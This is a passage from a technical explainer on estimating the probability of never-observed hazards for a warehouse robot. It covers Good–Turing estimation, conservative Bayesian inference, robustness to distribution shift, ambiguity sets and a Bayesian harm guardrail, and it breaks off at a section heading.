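Additive smoothing also requires a list of the possible outcomes, and Painsky notes that it performs poorly when the list is long compared with the sample. Suppose the engineers sort runs into 100,000 kinds. At most 30,000 of these can have appeared in the robot's log of 30,000 runs, so at least 70,000 are unseen. With a pseudocount of 1 for each kind, the estimated probability that the next run is of an unseen kind is at least 70,000/130,000, or 54%.

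### Good–Turing and the missing mass

The *missing mass* is the total probability of all kinds of event not yet observed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate it without a list of possible kinds. Their *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n. Suppose nobody was hurt in the robot's 30,000 runs, but its log includes 60 kinds of minor incident that happened once each, such as a burst bag of rice. The estimate is 60/30,000, or 0.002, so about one run in 500 should involve a kind of incident that isn't in the log.

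This works because a run removed at random from the log can stand in for the next run, with the other 29,999 as the record. The removed run is of a kind missing from that record only if it is one of the 60 whose kind appears once in the log, which has a probability of 60/30,000. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) gives the exact result that the average value of the estimate from n runs equals the average missing mass after n − 1 runs.

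The estimate gives no information about which unseen event will come next. If a person on the floor accounted for the whole 0.002, the probability of that event would be 200 times the break-even probability. If the 0.002 were divided equally among 1,000 unseen kinds of event, each would have a probability of 0.000002, a fifth of break-even. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort incidents, because logging pigeons separately for each aisle creates more kinds that appear only once. If no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero and the original problem returns.

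Mossel and Ohannessian also proved that no estimator can learn the missing mass to any desired relative accuracy for every distribution, however much data it has. For any estimator, there is some distribution on which its relative error keeps exceeding a fixed amount, with at least a fixed probability, at larger and larger sample sizes. The error relative to the true value matters here because an absolute error of just 0.001 in the missing mass is 100 times the robot's break-even probability.

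The proof starts with outcomes that have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It then splits every probability after the first between two outcomes, giving a quarter to one and three quarters to the other. Two distributions that differ only in which outcome of one pair gets the larger share can produce the same sample, while their missing masses differ in the ratio 7 to 5. An estimator uses only the sample, so it gives the same estimate for both distributions and must be wrong about at least one.

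The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that errors are usually large. A ratio of 7 to 5 would change the robot's decision only if the probability were already close to break-even. The fixed error in the proof is only one part in 10,000, though Mossel and Ohannessian say they made no serious attempt to improve that figure. The theorem doesn't affect upper bounds such as the rule of three, which aren't meant to be close to the true value.

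Accurate estimates are possible with further assumptions. Good–Turing works when the expected number of kinds seen once grows without limit as data accumulate, as it does for words in a language. If the engineers know that the probabilities fall by a constant factor from each kind to the next, they can estimate that factor from common incidents and use it to calculate the probability of rare ones. However, they would need evidence from outside the log to justify that assumption.

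### Conservative Bayesian inference

The robot's estimate depends heavily on the prior, and engineers can rarely justify a complete one. They may still be able to defend one statement about it, such as "we are 90% confident that a person lies in the path in at most one run in a million". *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic answer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with introducing the method. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies it to robots whose catastrophic failures are so rare that, in practice, the data engineers collect will contain none.

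Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use it for self-driving cars. Let θ be the assessors' confidence, before testing, that the failure rate is at most ε. They want to claim that the rate is at most some higher value p. The most pessimistic prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε, the worst rate that fits the belief. It puts the rest just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. After n clean trials, the confidence in the claim is at least:

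θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In their worked case, p is the death rate for human drivers in the United States in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε is the manufacturer's target, a rate 100 times lower. If the assessors are 90% confident before road testing that the car meets the target, they need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If they start with only 10% confidence, they need 476 million. The rule of three requires 275 million whatever they believed beforehand. No number of miles without a death can support a claim that the car is safer than its target, because the assessors' initial belief does not specify how likely any lower rate is.

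For the robot, let p be the break-even probability and ε be one in a million. Suppose engineers start out 90% confident that the true probability is at most ε. After 30,000 clean runs, they would be at least 92% confident that it is at most p. They would need about 83,000 clean runs to reach 95%.

But comparing expected losses requires the average probability of a person on the floor, and a different prior is the most pessimistic for that average. Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors who reuse a worst-case prior for a different question get answers that are too optimistic. Suppose the engineers' initial confidence is only 50%. After 30,000 clean runs, the worst-case average is 0.0000103, just above break-even, so the robot should slow down. The prior that was worst for the earlier claim would give 0.0000049, and the robot would go at full speed. That prior gives no weight to probabilities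 well above break-even, which would raise the average.

Safety assessors may also want to know how likely a system is to get through a future period without failing, such as a fleet's 100,000 runs tomorrow. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case answers to that question.

If runs may not be independent, more clean runs can reduce confidence that a system is reliable enough. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that this eventually happens when assessors don't have enough confidence before testing starts. A long clean record may only mean that the runs were very similar to each other.

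Two applications appeared in August 2026. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If no failures occur, the assessor needs the same number of decisions for 95% confidence whether or not they distinguish the two types of failure.

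A single failure, however, reduces the worst-case confidence to zero if the log records the type of failure but the assessor has set a minimum only for the total failure rate. No number of clean decisions can then restore it. Under the most pessimistic prior, a monitor that meets the standard can fail in only one way, and the failure that occurred was of the other type, so this is another case of Cromwell's rule. Setting a small positive minimum for each type of failure solves the problem. An assessor can also regain confidence if the log doesn't record the type, but only because the missing detail would have made that impossible. Salako and Muhammad warn that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even in a conservative analysis.

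The other application concerns a car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a numerical example in which assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They assess the claim that the car fails in at most one summer driving situation in 1,000. After 200 summer situations without a failure, worst-case confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises it to about 89.9%. Further winter driving raises confidence by less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe.

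### When many hazards are unseen

Suppose the engineers listed 1,000 dangerous events before the runs began, and none of them occurred. If the engineers give each event the rule-of-three value of 0.0001, and no two events can happen in the same run, the total probability is 0.1, or one dangerous incident in every ten runs. At that rate, the 30,000 runs should have contained about 3,000 incidents instead of none.

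Each bound is valid on its own, but the hazards can't all have probabilities as high as their bounds. The engineers can bound the total by treating "anything on the list" as a single event. That event has not happened in 30,000 runs, so the rule of three limits its probability to 0.0001. One hazard could account for all of that probability, but only if the other 999 had probabilities near zero. On average, each hazard has a probability of at most one in 10 million, which is 100 times below break-even.

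The right number to use therefore depends on the precaution. If each event would do 1,000,000 units of harm and slowing down protects against everything on the list, the robot should slow down, because it would lose 10 units to prevent up to 100 units of expected harm. If each hazard needs its own precaution, and each precaution loses 10 units, taking all of them would lose 10,000 units per run to prevent the same expected harm. The engineers would then need other evidence, such as workplace injury records, to decide which hazards should get most of the 0.0001.

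It matters that the engineers wrote the list beforehand. Suppose instead that a warehouse has 1,000 kinds of incident, each with a true probability of 0.00012. Each has a 2.7% chance of being absent from 30,000 runs, so about 27 will be absent. If the engineers notice these 27 gaps and apply the rule of three to each, every limit will be 0.0001, which is below the true probability. The same limit on their combined probability fails too. For a list of whatever happens to be missing, the right quantity is the missing mass, which was 0.002 in the Good–Turing example, 20 times the rule-of-three limit.

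Painsky gives an example from a New Zealand health ministry report for 2006, which covered 75 types of cancer. The 58 new cases among Māori women and girls under 30 included only 37 of those types. Anyone who asks about the other 38 is choosing them because they were absent. A simple correction for this is to divide the 5% error rate by M, the number of kinds that could have occurred, which gives an upper bound of ln(M/0.05)/n that holds for every unseen kind at once. For 1,000 kinds and 30,000 runs, the bound is 0.00033. Colombi and colleagues point out that M has to include the kinds that did occur, because correcting only for the missing ones makes the bound too low.

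They also use such bounds to decide when to stop collecting data. With 1,000 possible kinds, the simple bound falls to the robot's break-even probability after about 990,000 runs. The engineers could then be 95% confident that every kind more probable than that had appeared at least once.

If the engineers can't say how many kinds are possible, they can use Painsky's bound for cases in which each run has exactly one outcome. The bound doesn't grow with the number of kinds, and for 30,000 runs it is about 0.00036. So the engineers can use 0.0001 as the minimum for a person on the floor if they thought of that event before the runs began, but they need 0.00036 if they thought of it only because it was missing from the log.

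## Allowing for differences between training and the real world

Suppose the engineers move the robot to a second warehouse, where a night crew sometimes lies down to clean under the racks. The 30,000 clean runs came from the first warehouse, which had no such crew. Another million clean runs in the first warehouse would lower the rule-of-three bound to about 0.000003, which is below break-even, but would contain no information about the night crew. The engineers need a separate allowance for distribution shift, one that doesn't shrink as they collect more training data.

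### The chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a scientific estimate of a risk is really the probability of the event if the argument behind the estimate is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An argument that X is impossible shows only that P(X | A) is zero, so P(X) can still be positive. For the robot, A means that the model is sound for the floor where the robot will work. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is unsound, and that if it is, a person lies in the path in 1% of runs. If the model's estimate is zero, the overall probability is 0 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. This equals the rule-of-three bound, so the robot again slows down. If the engineers have already replaced the zero with 0.000033 from the rule of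 succession, the total is about 0.00013. Doubt about a model can also lower an estimate, unless the estimate is already zero.

Records of past mistakes give some idea of how often arguments are unsound. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that medical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain a mistake. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, put the risk of creating matter that would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

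The 1% chance of a person on the floor if the model is unsound is much harder to justify, because a mistake in an argument does not always hide a danger. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case in 2005. The case treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A mistake did hide a danger in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The designers' model neglected lithium-7's contribution, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

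Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to use for P(X | not A). One of their examples sets both P(X | not A) and P(not A) at one in 1,000. With those values, the robot's estimate would be one in a million, and it would go at full speed. The formula identifies the probabilities the engineers need, but the robot's decision depends on the values they choose.

If people lay in the path in 1% of runs on the training floor, the log should contain about 300 cases, but it contains none. Unless the log failed to record them, the 1% figure must apply to a deployment floor that differs from the training floor, and the evidence for it must come from other floors.

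Suppose the company has installed robots at 200 sites. At two of them, conditions differed from training in a way that put someone in the path about once in 1,000 runs. The engineers can then estimate P(not A) as 0.01 and P(X | not A) as 0.001. The product is 0.00001, which equals the break-even probability. Two sites are too few for a precise estimate, but using them is better than picking a round number.

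A second argument for safety can reduce the allowance. If the aisle also has a locked gate, and the argument for relying on the gate has a 1% chance of being unsound, the probability that both arguments fail is 0.0001, provided they fail independently. With a 1% chance of a person on the floor when both fail, the allowance is 0.000001, which is below break-even. The calculation would not hold if there were a night crew that the engineers hadn't been told about and that had keys to the gate, because the crew would defeat both arguments.

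Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper, which could itself contain a mistake. Suppose the engineers think there is only a 10% chance that they should use the formula, and a 90% chance that they should accept the model's estimate of zero. Their estimate then falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001, so even serious doubt about the method reduces it only tenfold.

### The dispute over unprecedented catastrophes

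The company can calculate a frequency from its 200 sites, but no such frequency exists for a catastrophe that has never happened anywhere. The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that evidence can't determine a single probability for such an event.

The essay calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same value based on the available evidence. The probability of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, although no human has seen one, because astronomers can keep measuring orbits, and each measurement bears directly on the risk. The essay's main example of a non-canonical probability is the chance that AI will kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building very advanced AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied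 with a parable in which the AI is an incoming asteroid.

By Bayes' theorem, if two theories predict everything observed so far equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change. For example, one engineer might expect the second warehouse to be like the first and put the probability of a person in the path at one in a million. Another might expect a night crew and put it at one in 1,000. Both expected clean runs in the first warehouse, so 30,000 clean runs there, or even 30 million, would not give either engineer a reason to change their mind.

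New evidence may even increase disagreement. If an AI system finds a large number of unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that its abilities are growing faster than people can control them, while another may expect the shock to lead to regulation that lowers the risk. In the essay's mathematical model, two sides will probably never agree if more than half of new observations widen the gap between them.

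Critics reply that there can be plenty of evidence about an event that has never happened. Astronomers on a planet that no large object had ever hit could still see a moon-sized one coming and use physics to predict the result. Arguments about AI likewise rest on claims about algorithms, economics and politics that people can check against everyday events. The essay answers that the astronomers agree on the mechanism, whereas people who disagree about AI dispute the mechanism, and everyday events fit both sides' accounts.

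This answer depends on the premise that the rival accounts predict the same observations. If they differ on anything observable before the catastrophe, evidence can start to distinguish between them. The essay's own remedy relies on such differences. It recommends that people who hold rival accounts agree in advance on an observable event that must come before the catastrophe, and on whether seeing it should raise or lower their estimates.

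In a warehouse, such precursors are easy to find, so the engineers can estimate the probability of someone lying in the robot's path without waiting for it to happen. Suppose they observe the second site for a month and find that someone slips near the robot's route once in every 2,000 runs, and they estimate from injury records that one slip in 20 leaves a person lying in the path. The probability from slips alone is then 1/40,000, or 0.000025, which is two and a half times break-even.

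The essay also objects to defining catastrophes as a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because no finite period of observation can confirm such a loss when recovery might always come later. Observation can, however, confirm that a person is on a floor.

If the engineers refuse to give a number because there is no usable precursor, the controller will have no entry for the event and will choose a speed as if its probability were zero. Choosing 1% because it sounds modest is no better, since 1% is 1,000 times the break-even probability. The engineers can instead consider the whole range of values that someone could defend, much as Bostrom works out the best decision for every level of risk from 1% to 99%. But the two engineers' range runs from one in a million, which favours full speed, to one in 1,000, which favours slowing down, so they also need a rule for choosing between the two.

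### Ambiguity sets and contamination

An *ambiguity set* is the collection of distributions that a cautious decision-maker treats as possible. The decision-maker finds each action's highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, then chooses the action for which that loss is lowest.

*Contamination* is one of the simplest ways to build such a set. With probability 1 − ε, the outcome comes from the training distribution P. With probability ε, it comes from some other distribution H, about which the decision-maker assumes nothing:

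Q = (1 − ε)P + εH

For an action with loss L, the expected loss under Q is:

E_Q[L] = (1 − ε)E_P[L] + εE_H[L]

An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so E_H[L] is at most max L. It reaches max L when H puts all its probability on the outcome with the largest loss. The worst-case expected loss is therefore:

(1 − ε)E_P[L] + ε max L

This is the model-error formula with P(not A) equal to ε and P(X | not A) equal to 1. The second term is the hardest to estimate, so contamination uses its worst possible value instead. With an ε of 0.01, the robot's worst-case expected loss at full speed is 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000, compared with 100 under the earlier estimate of 0.0001. Slowing down loses 10 in either case, so the robot slows down for any ε above 0.00001.

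### Why the increase must depend on the action

The robot slows down in that calculation only because slowing down removes the danger. Suppose H can also include a battery explosion that does 1,000,000 units of damage in total, whatever the robot's speed. Both actions now have the same worst loss:

- full speed: (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × 1,000,000
- slowing down: (1 − ε) × 10 + ε × 1,000,000

For any ε below 1, full speed is better by 10(1 − ε), so the rule meant to make the robot cautious leads to the same choice as the model's original probability of zero.

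The same thing happens with any number of actions if they all have the same largest loss M. The worst-case expected loss of each is then (1 − ε)E_P[L] + εM. The rule multiplies every action's ordinary expected loss by the same positive number and adds the same constant, so the ranking doesn't change.

Ord and colleagues answer the objection that their formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, with a similar argument. Nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so the world seems just as likely to end if one holds on to the pencil. The expected losses from the two choices are then equal.

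To get useful caution, the engineers have to state which event they fear and how each action affects it. They can restrict H to runs with a person on the floor, where the choice of speed matters. They should also vary ε with the situation. In an open aisle, where the sensors cover the whole floor well beyond the robot's stopping distance, the chance of an undetected person is much smaller than at a blind corner. If only one run in 20 passes a blind corner, slowing down only on those runs loses an average of 0.5 units per run instead of 10.

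*Learning When to Stop* (2026) makes the precaution depend only on the agent's situation. It gives agents that learn by imitating an expert a rule for stopping when they leave the range of situations covered by their training. The method requires neither access to the new environment nor any limit on how much it differs from training. It guarantees limits on how often the agent would stop in training and how much it can lose in the new environment before it stops. A warehouse robot could use such a rule if stopping were safe and its sensors detected the unfamiliar situation in time.

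### Which ambiguity sets can include an unseen event

Many methods define an ambiguity set as all distributions within some distance, or *radius*, of P. Whether the set includes an event that P gives zero depends on how they measure the distance. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln[Q(x)/P(x)]

If P(x) is zero and Q(x) is positive, the ratio is infinite and so is the sum. Any finite radius therefore excludes Q, so every distribution in the set gives zero probability to a person on the floor, and the robot calculates no danger in going at full speed. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) note in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* that sets based on the chi-squared divergence, which adds up (Q − P)²/P, also stay within the training support.

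Sets of this kind can only change how common the training outcomes are. *Imagine Beyond!* (2025) describes robust training with a KL limit as weighting each training example, with weights that average 1. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise derives a worst-case distribution by reweighting the original one.

The result is very different if the event starts with even a tiny positive probability. Raising it from p to q requires a KL radius of at least:

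q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The KL divergence from one in a million to the break-even probability is about 0.000014, and from one in a trillion it is still only about 0.00015. Engineers can therefore use a KL set effectively if they first replace the estimate of zero with a minimum probability based on the amount of data.

Reversing P and Q also changes the result. KL(P‖Q) weights each term by P(x), so an event with zero probability under P adds nothing to the sum. If Q gives that event probability q and reduces all other probabilities in proportion, the radius needed to include Q is only −ln(1 − q), which is close to q when q is small.

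The *total variation* distance between P and Q is half the sum of |Q(x) − P(x)|. If the engineers move a probability of ρ from ordinary runs to runs with a person on the floor, the distance is exactly ρ, so a set with radius ρ allows the event a probability of up to ρ. The set also contains every distribution that contamination allows with ε equal to ρ. However, *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier theoretical work on total variation sets used a definition that keeps Q within the support of P, so those sets can't add events that have zero probability under P.

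The *Wasserstein* distance between P and Q is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn P into Q. It requires a measure of how far apart two outcomes are. Moving a probability of q over a distance of d adds q × d to the average, so a radius of r allows an unseen event a probability of up to r/d. Suppose the engineers decide that a run with someone lying in the path is 2 units away from a run with a worker kneeling there and 10 units away from a run with an empty aisle. With a radius of 0.0001, the probability of someone lying in the path can be up to 0.00005 if at least two of the 30,000 runs included a kneeling worker. If every aisle was empty, the limit is 0.00001. A Wasserstein set can therefore take similar cases into account, but the limit it gives depends on distances that someone has to choose.

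| Ambiguity set | Highest probability allowed for an event that P gives zero |
|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P) at most r | 0 |
| Chi-squared divergence at most r | 0 |
| KL(P‖Q) at most r | 1 − e^(−r), or about r |
| Contamination with share ε | ε |
| Total variation at most ρ, defined without a support restriction | ρ |
| Wasserstein distance at most r, with the event d away from the training runs | r/d, up to 1 |

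None of these sets can add a feature that the model lacks, so the model must already be able to describe a person on the floor.

### What an agent can't learn from its training environment

Including an unseen event in an ambiguity set can give an agent a reason to avoid the event, but provides no information about what to do if it happens. Research on distributionally robust reinforcement learning has made this limit precise. There, the ambiguity set covers an environment's *transitions*, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action.

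Lu and colleagues proved that an agent can't, in general, learn the policy with the best worst case purely by trial and error in its training environment. Their proof uses an environment with two states. The agent earns 1 point for each step in the good state and nothing in the bad state. Each run lasts three steps and starts in the good state, and in training the agent always stays there. In the worst case within a total variation radius of ρ, the agent falls from the good state into the bad one with probability ρ at each move. One of two actions is then more likely to bring it back, but the agent never reaches the bad state in training, so it can't learn which one.

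Suppose ρ is 0.1, and the two actions bring the agent back with probabilities that differ by 0.4. Choosing the worse one loses an average of 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04 points per run. The agent has no evidence about which action is better, so in at least one of the two possible environments it loses an average of at least 0.02 points per run. That adds up to at least 20 points over 1,000 runs and 20,000 over a million. The loss per run doesn't shrink with practice, as it would in an ordinary learning problem. Lu and colleagues call this problem the *curse of support shift*.

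A tiny chance of reaching the bad state in training barely helps. If each step of a 30-step run had a 2^(−30) chance of leading there, the agent would need about 36 million runs to expect a single visit.

For the robot, the bad state could be a skid on spilled oil. Assigning oil a minimum probability may justify a lower speed, but if the training floor was always dry, the robot has had no chance to learn whether to brake or steer when its wheels lose grip.

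The difficulty disappears if the agent can practise from any chosen state, for example in a simulator that engineers can start in the middle of a skid. It also disappears if the agent's dataset already covers the states it will meet in deployment.

Lu and colleagues avoid the hardness result in another way, by assuming that some state has a worst-case value of zero. One example is a *fail-state*, where the agent earns nothing and can't escape. The worst distribution then moves probability to the fail-state, where the agent has nothing to learn because its actions make no difference. Under this assumption, they prove that a total variation set gives the same worst-case value as a set that stays within the training support, with future rewards multiplied by 1 − ρ. In the second set, no outcome is more than 1/(1 − ρ) times as probable as in training, or about 1.11 times when ρ is 0.1. *Distributionally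 Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves a similar hardness result for several interacting agents and avoids it with the same assumption. The assumption fits a robot whose run ends when it hits someone, but not one that can skid and recover.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, limit the *supremal visitation ratio* instead of relying on fail-states. This ratio is the largest factor by which any state is more common in the worst case than in training, for any policy and at any step. If the agent reaches a state in 1% of worst-case runs and 0.01% of training runs, that state's ratio is 100. They prove that in the hardest environments with a ratio of C, the total loss over K runs grows at least in proportion to √(CK), and that their algorithm achieves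 the same dependence on C and K. If the ratio is 100 times larger, the algorithm therefore needs about 100 times as many runs to reach the same average loss. If a state never occurs in training but can occur in the worst case, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, need neither assumption for KL and chi-squared sets. They say rarely visited states don't cause the same problem in these sets. However, rare transitions can still make learning very slow. He and colleagues construct very hard environments for both kinds of set, and the amount of data Ghosh and colleagues require for KL sets is inversely proportional to the smallest positive transition probability.

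These sets exclude transitions that never occur in training. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) defines its ambiguity set this way because an agent can't observe states outside the training support. If a robot's training never included a person lying on the floor, the guarantee covers only deployment environments where that never happens either.

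### Choosing ε or the radius

*Imagine Beyond!* notes that when there is no ready-made ambiguity set, researchers usually rely on rules of thumb. A common one bases the radius on the sample size, so that the set probably contains the true training distribution. This allows for having too few runs, but not for distribution shift. After enough runs on a dry floor, the radius would be close to zero and the robot would have almost no allowance for oil.

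The company can use earlier deployments to estimate how large the shift might be. Suppose it measures how far the incident frequencies at each of 20 earlier sites were from those in training, and uses the largest distance as the radius. If the new site is as likely as any of the others to be the farthest from training, it has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of lying outside the set. This reasoning fails if the new site differs in kind, for example because it is the first with a night crew.

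The engineers also have to check whether the radius applies to a whole run or to each step. Reinforcement-learning methods commonly allow a separate worst case for every state and action, so the danger can arise at every step. With a radius of 0.00001 per step and 100 steps, the probability that it arises at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100, or about 0.001, which is 100 times break-even. Limiting the probability to 0.0001 per run would require a radius of about 0.000001 per step.

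A larger radius can also change how much data the agent needs. In the analysis by He and colleagues, a larger radius allows bigger shifts toward states that the agent rarely visits in training, so learning takes longer. Lu and colleagues find that when some state has a worst-case value of zero, the agent needs less data as the radius ρ grows beyond 1/H, where H is the number of steps in a run. With a fail-state, one reason is that the worst case tends to end the run early, which leaves less future reward to estimate.

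In *Does a better model yield a better argument?*, Ben-Haim (2017) warns that the probability that a model contains an error is highly uncertain, and that the most sophisticated model may not be the least likely to contain one. He uses *info-gap decision theory*, a method for finding how wrong an estimate could be before a decision stops giving an acceptable result.

The robot's engineers can apply the same idea without choosing a value for ε. When contamination is restricted to a person on the floor, full speed is the better choice only if ε is below 0.00001. The engineers would have to be more than 99.999% confident that the new warehouse has no difference that puts someone in the robot's path. That confidence would be hard to defend, since Ord and colleagues consider one in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in even a single simple calculation. But if slowing down lost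 10,000 units instead of 10, the threshold would be 1%. Reasonable estimates of ε could then fall on either side, and the engineers would need to find out more about the new warehouse before choosing a speed.

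## Acting on the most pessimistic hypothesis the data allow

Of the two engineers who disagreed about the second warehouse, one expected it to be like the first and the other expected a night crew. Under contamination, they would ignore these specific hypotheses and assume the worst. They could instead give each hypothesis a weight, revise the weights as evidence arrives, and act on the most pessimistic hypothesis that remains plausible.

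In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a *guardrail*, which blocks an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. They compare the hypotheses to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote goes wrong if that member is in the minority. It is safe to believe whichever member predicts the most harm, but one member with a far-fetched theory could then block every action. The guardrail therefore uses the highest prediction of harm among the members whose theories are plausible enough.

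### How the guardrail works

The guardrail uses Bayes' theorem to keep a *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis given the observations so far. When the robot's planner proposes an action, the guardrail calculates the probability of harm under each plausible hypothesis and blocks the action if the highest one exceeds the threshold. Suppose the robot is about to start work in the second warehouse, the threshold is the break-even probability of 0.00001, and the engineers have three hypotheses.

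| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Weight after 30,000 clean runs in the first warehouse | Probability of hitting someone at full speed in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty floor: nobody ever lies down in either warehouse | 0.900 | 0.940 | 0 |
| Rare accident: someone lies in the path once in 50,000 runs in both | 0.095 | 0.054 | 0.00002 |
| Night crew: nobody lies down in the first, but someone is in the path once in 1,000 runs in the second | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

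The clean runs count against the rare-accident hypothesis, under which such a record had only a 55% chance. They don't help us choose between the other two hypotheses, because a clean record was certain under both.

A robot that acted only on the most likely hypothesis would go at full speed. A robot that averaged over all three hypotheses using the engineers' weights would do the same, because the average probability of a collision is 0.0000063, and slowing down would lose 10 units to prevent 6.3 units of expected harm. A guardrail that blocks full speed here is deliberately more cautious than minimizing expected loss requires.

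Bengio and colleagues prove two main bounds on the true probability of harm. The first, Proposition 3.3, is for independent observations that all come from one distribution. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and selects the hypothesis with the largest product. After enough observations:

P(harm | action, true hypothesis) ≤ P(harm | action, selected hypothesis)

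This holds because the true hypothesis eventually has the largest weight, so any hypothesis with a larger product must predict more harm than the true one does. In the example, the products are 0, 0.0000011 and 0.0000052, so the guardrail selects the night-crew hypothesis, which puts the probability of a collision at 0.001. That is 100 times the threshold, so the guardrail blocks full speed.

However, Proposition 3.3 doesn't guarantee this result, because it requires every hypothesis to predict different data. The empty-floor and night-crew hypotheses predict the same data in the first warehouse. Suppose the engineers add a hypothesis that someone is in the path once in 10,000 runs, again only in the second warehouse, and give it 20 times the weight of the night-crew hypothesis. Its product is then twice that of the night-crew hypothesis, so the guardrail selects it. If there is a night crew,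 the guardrail underestimates the danger tenfold, and more runs in the first warehouse will never correct the error.

The second bound, Proposition 4.5, allows the data to change over time and allows hypotheses to predict the same data. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any of these hypotheses predicts. A smaller α keeps less likely hypotheses in play and makes the guardrail more cautious. With the three original hypotheses:

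| α | Hypotheses kept | Highest probability of harm | Full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Empty floor | 0 | Allowed |
| 0.01 | Empty floor, rare accident | 0.00002 | Blocked |
| 0.001 | All three | 0.001 | Blocked |

Let δ be the chance of failure that the engineers will accept. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the harm of any action at any time. The night-crew hypothesis had a prior weight of 0.005, so if it is true, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00025. With an α of 0.001, the guaranteed confidence is only a little under 80%. The engineers don't know which hypothesis is true, so they have to choose α for the least likely hypothesis they want to cover.

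The proof uses the fact that the true hypothesis seldom loses much of its weight. Bengio and colleagues compare 1 divided by that weight to a share price and show that the price never rises on average, so nobody can expect to profit from buying the share. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising 20-fold, an investor could buy at the start, sell after the rise and make money on average. So the true hypothesis has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior weight.

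### The true hypothesis needs a prior above zero

Both bounds fail if the true hypothesis has a prior of zero. If the floor is empty under every hypothesis on the engineers' list, the highest probability of a collision is zero for any α, and the robot still goes at full speed. The guardrail has moved the original problem from events to hypotheses. It can correct a learned probability of zero for a person lying on the floor only if someone has given positive weight to a hypothesis in which people lie there.

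High confidence in one hypothesis doesn't show that any of the hypotheses considered is true. Bengio and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin when only two hypotheses have positive weight: that the coin favours heads, and that it favours tails by the same amount. Both are false, yet each repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to certainty, so the weights never settle.

Hypotheses still have an advantage, because one hypothesis can cover events that nobody has listed. For example, "the second warehouse has some floor-level activity that the first lacked" covers a night crew, an electrician under a rack and a child who has wandered in. But as with contamination, this hypothesis helps only if the harm it predicts depends on the robot's speed.

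### The exploding bandit

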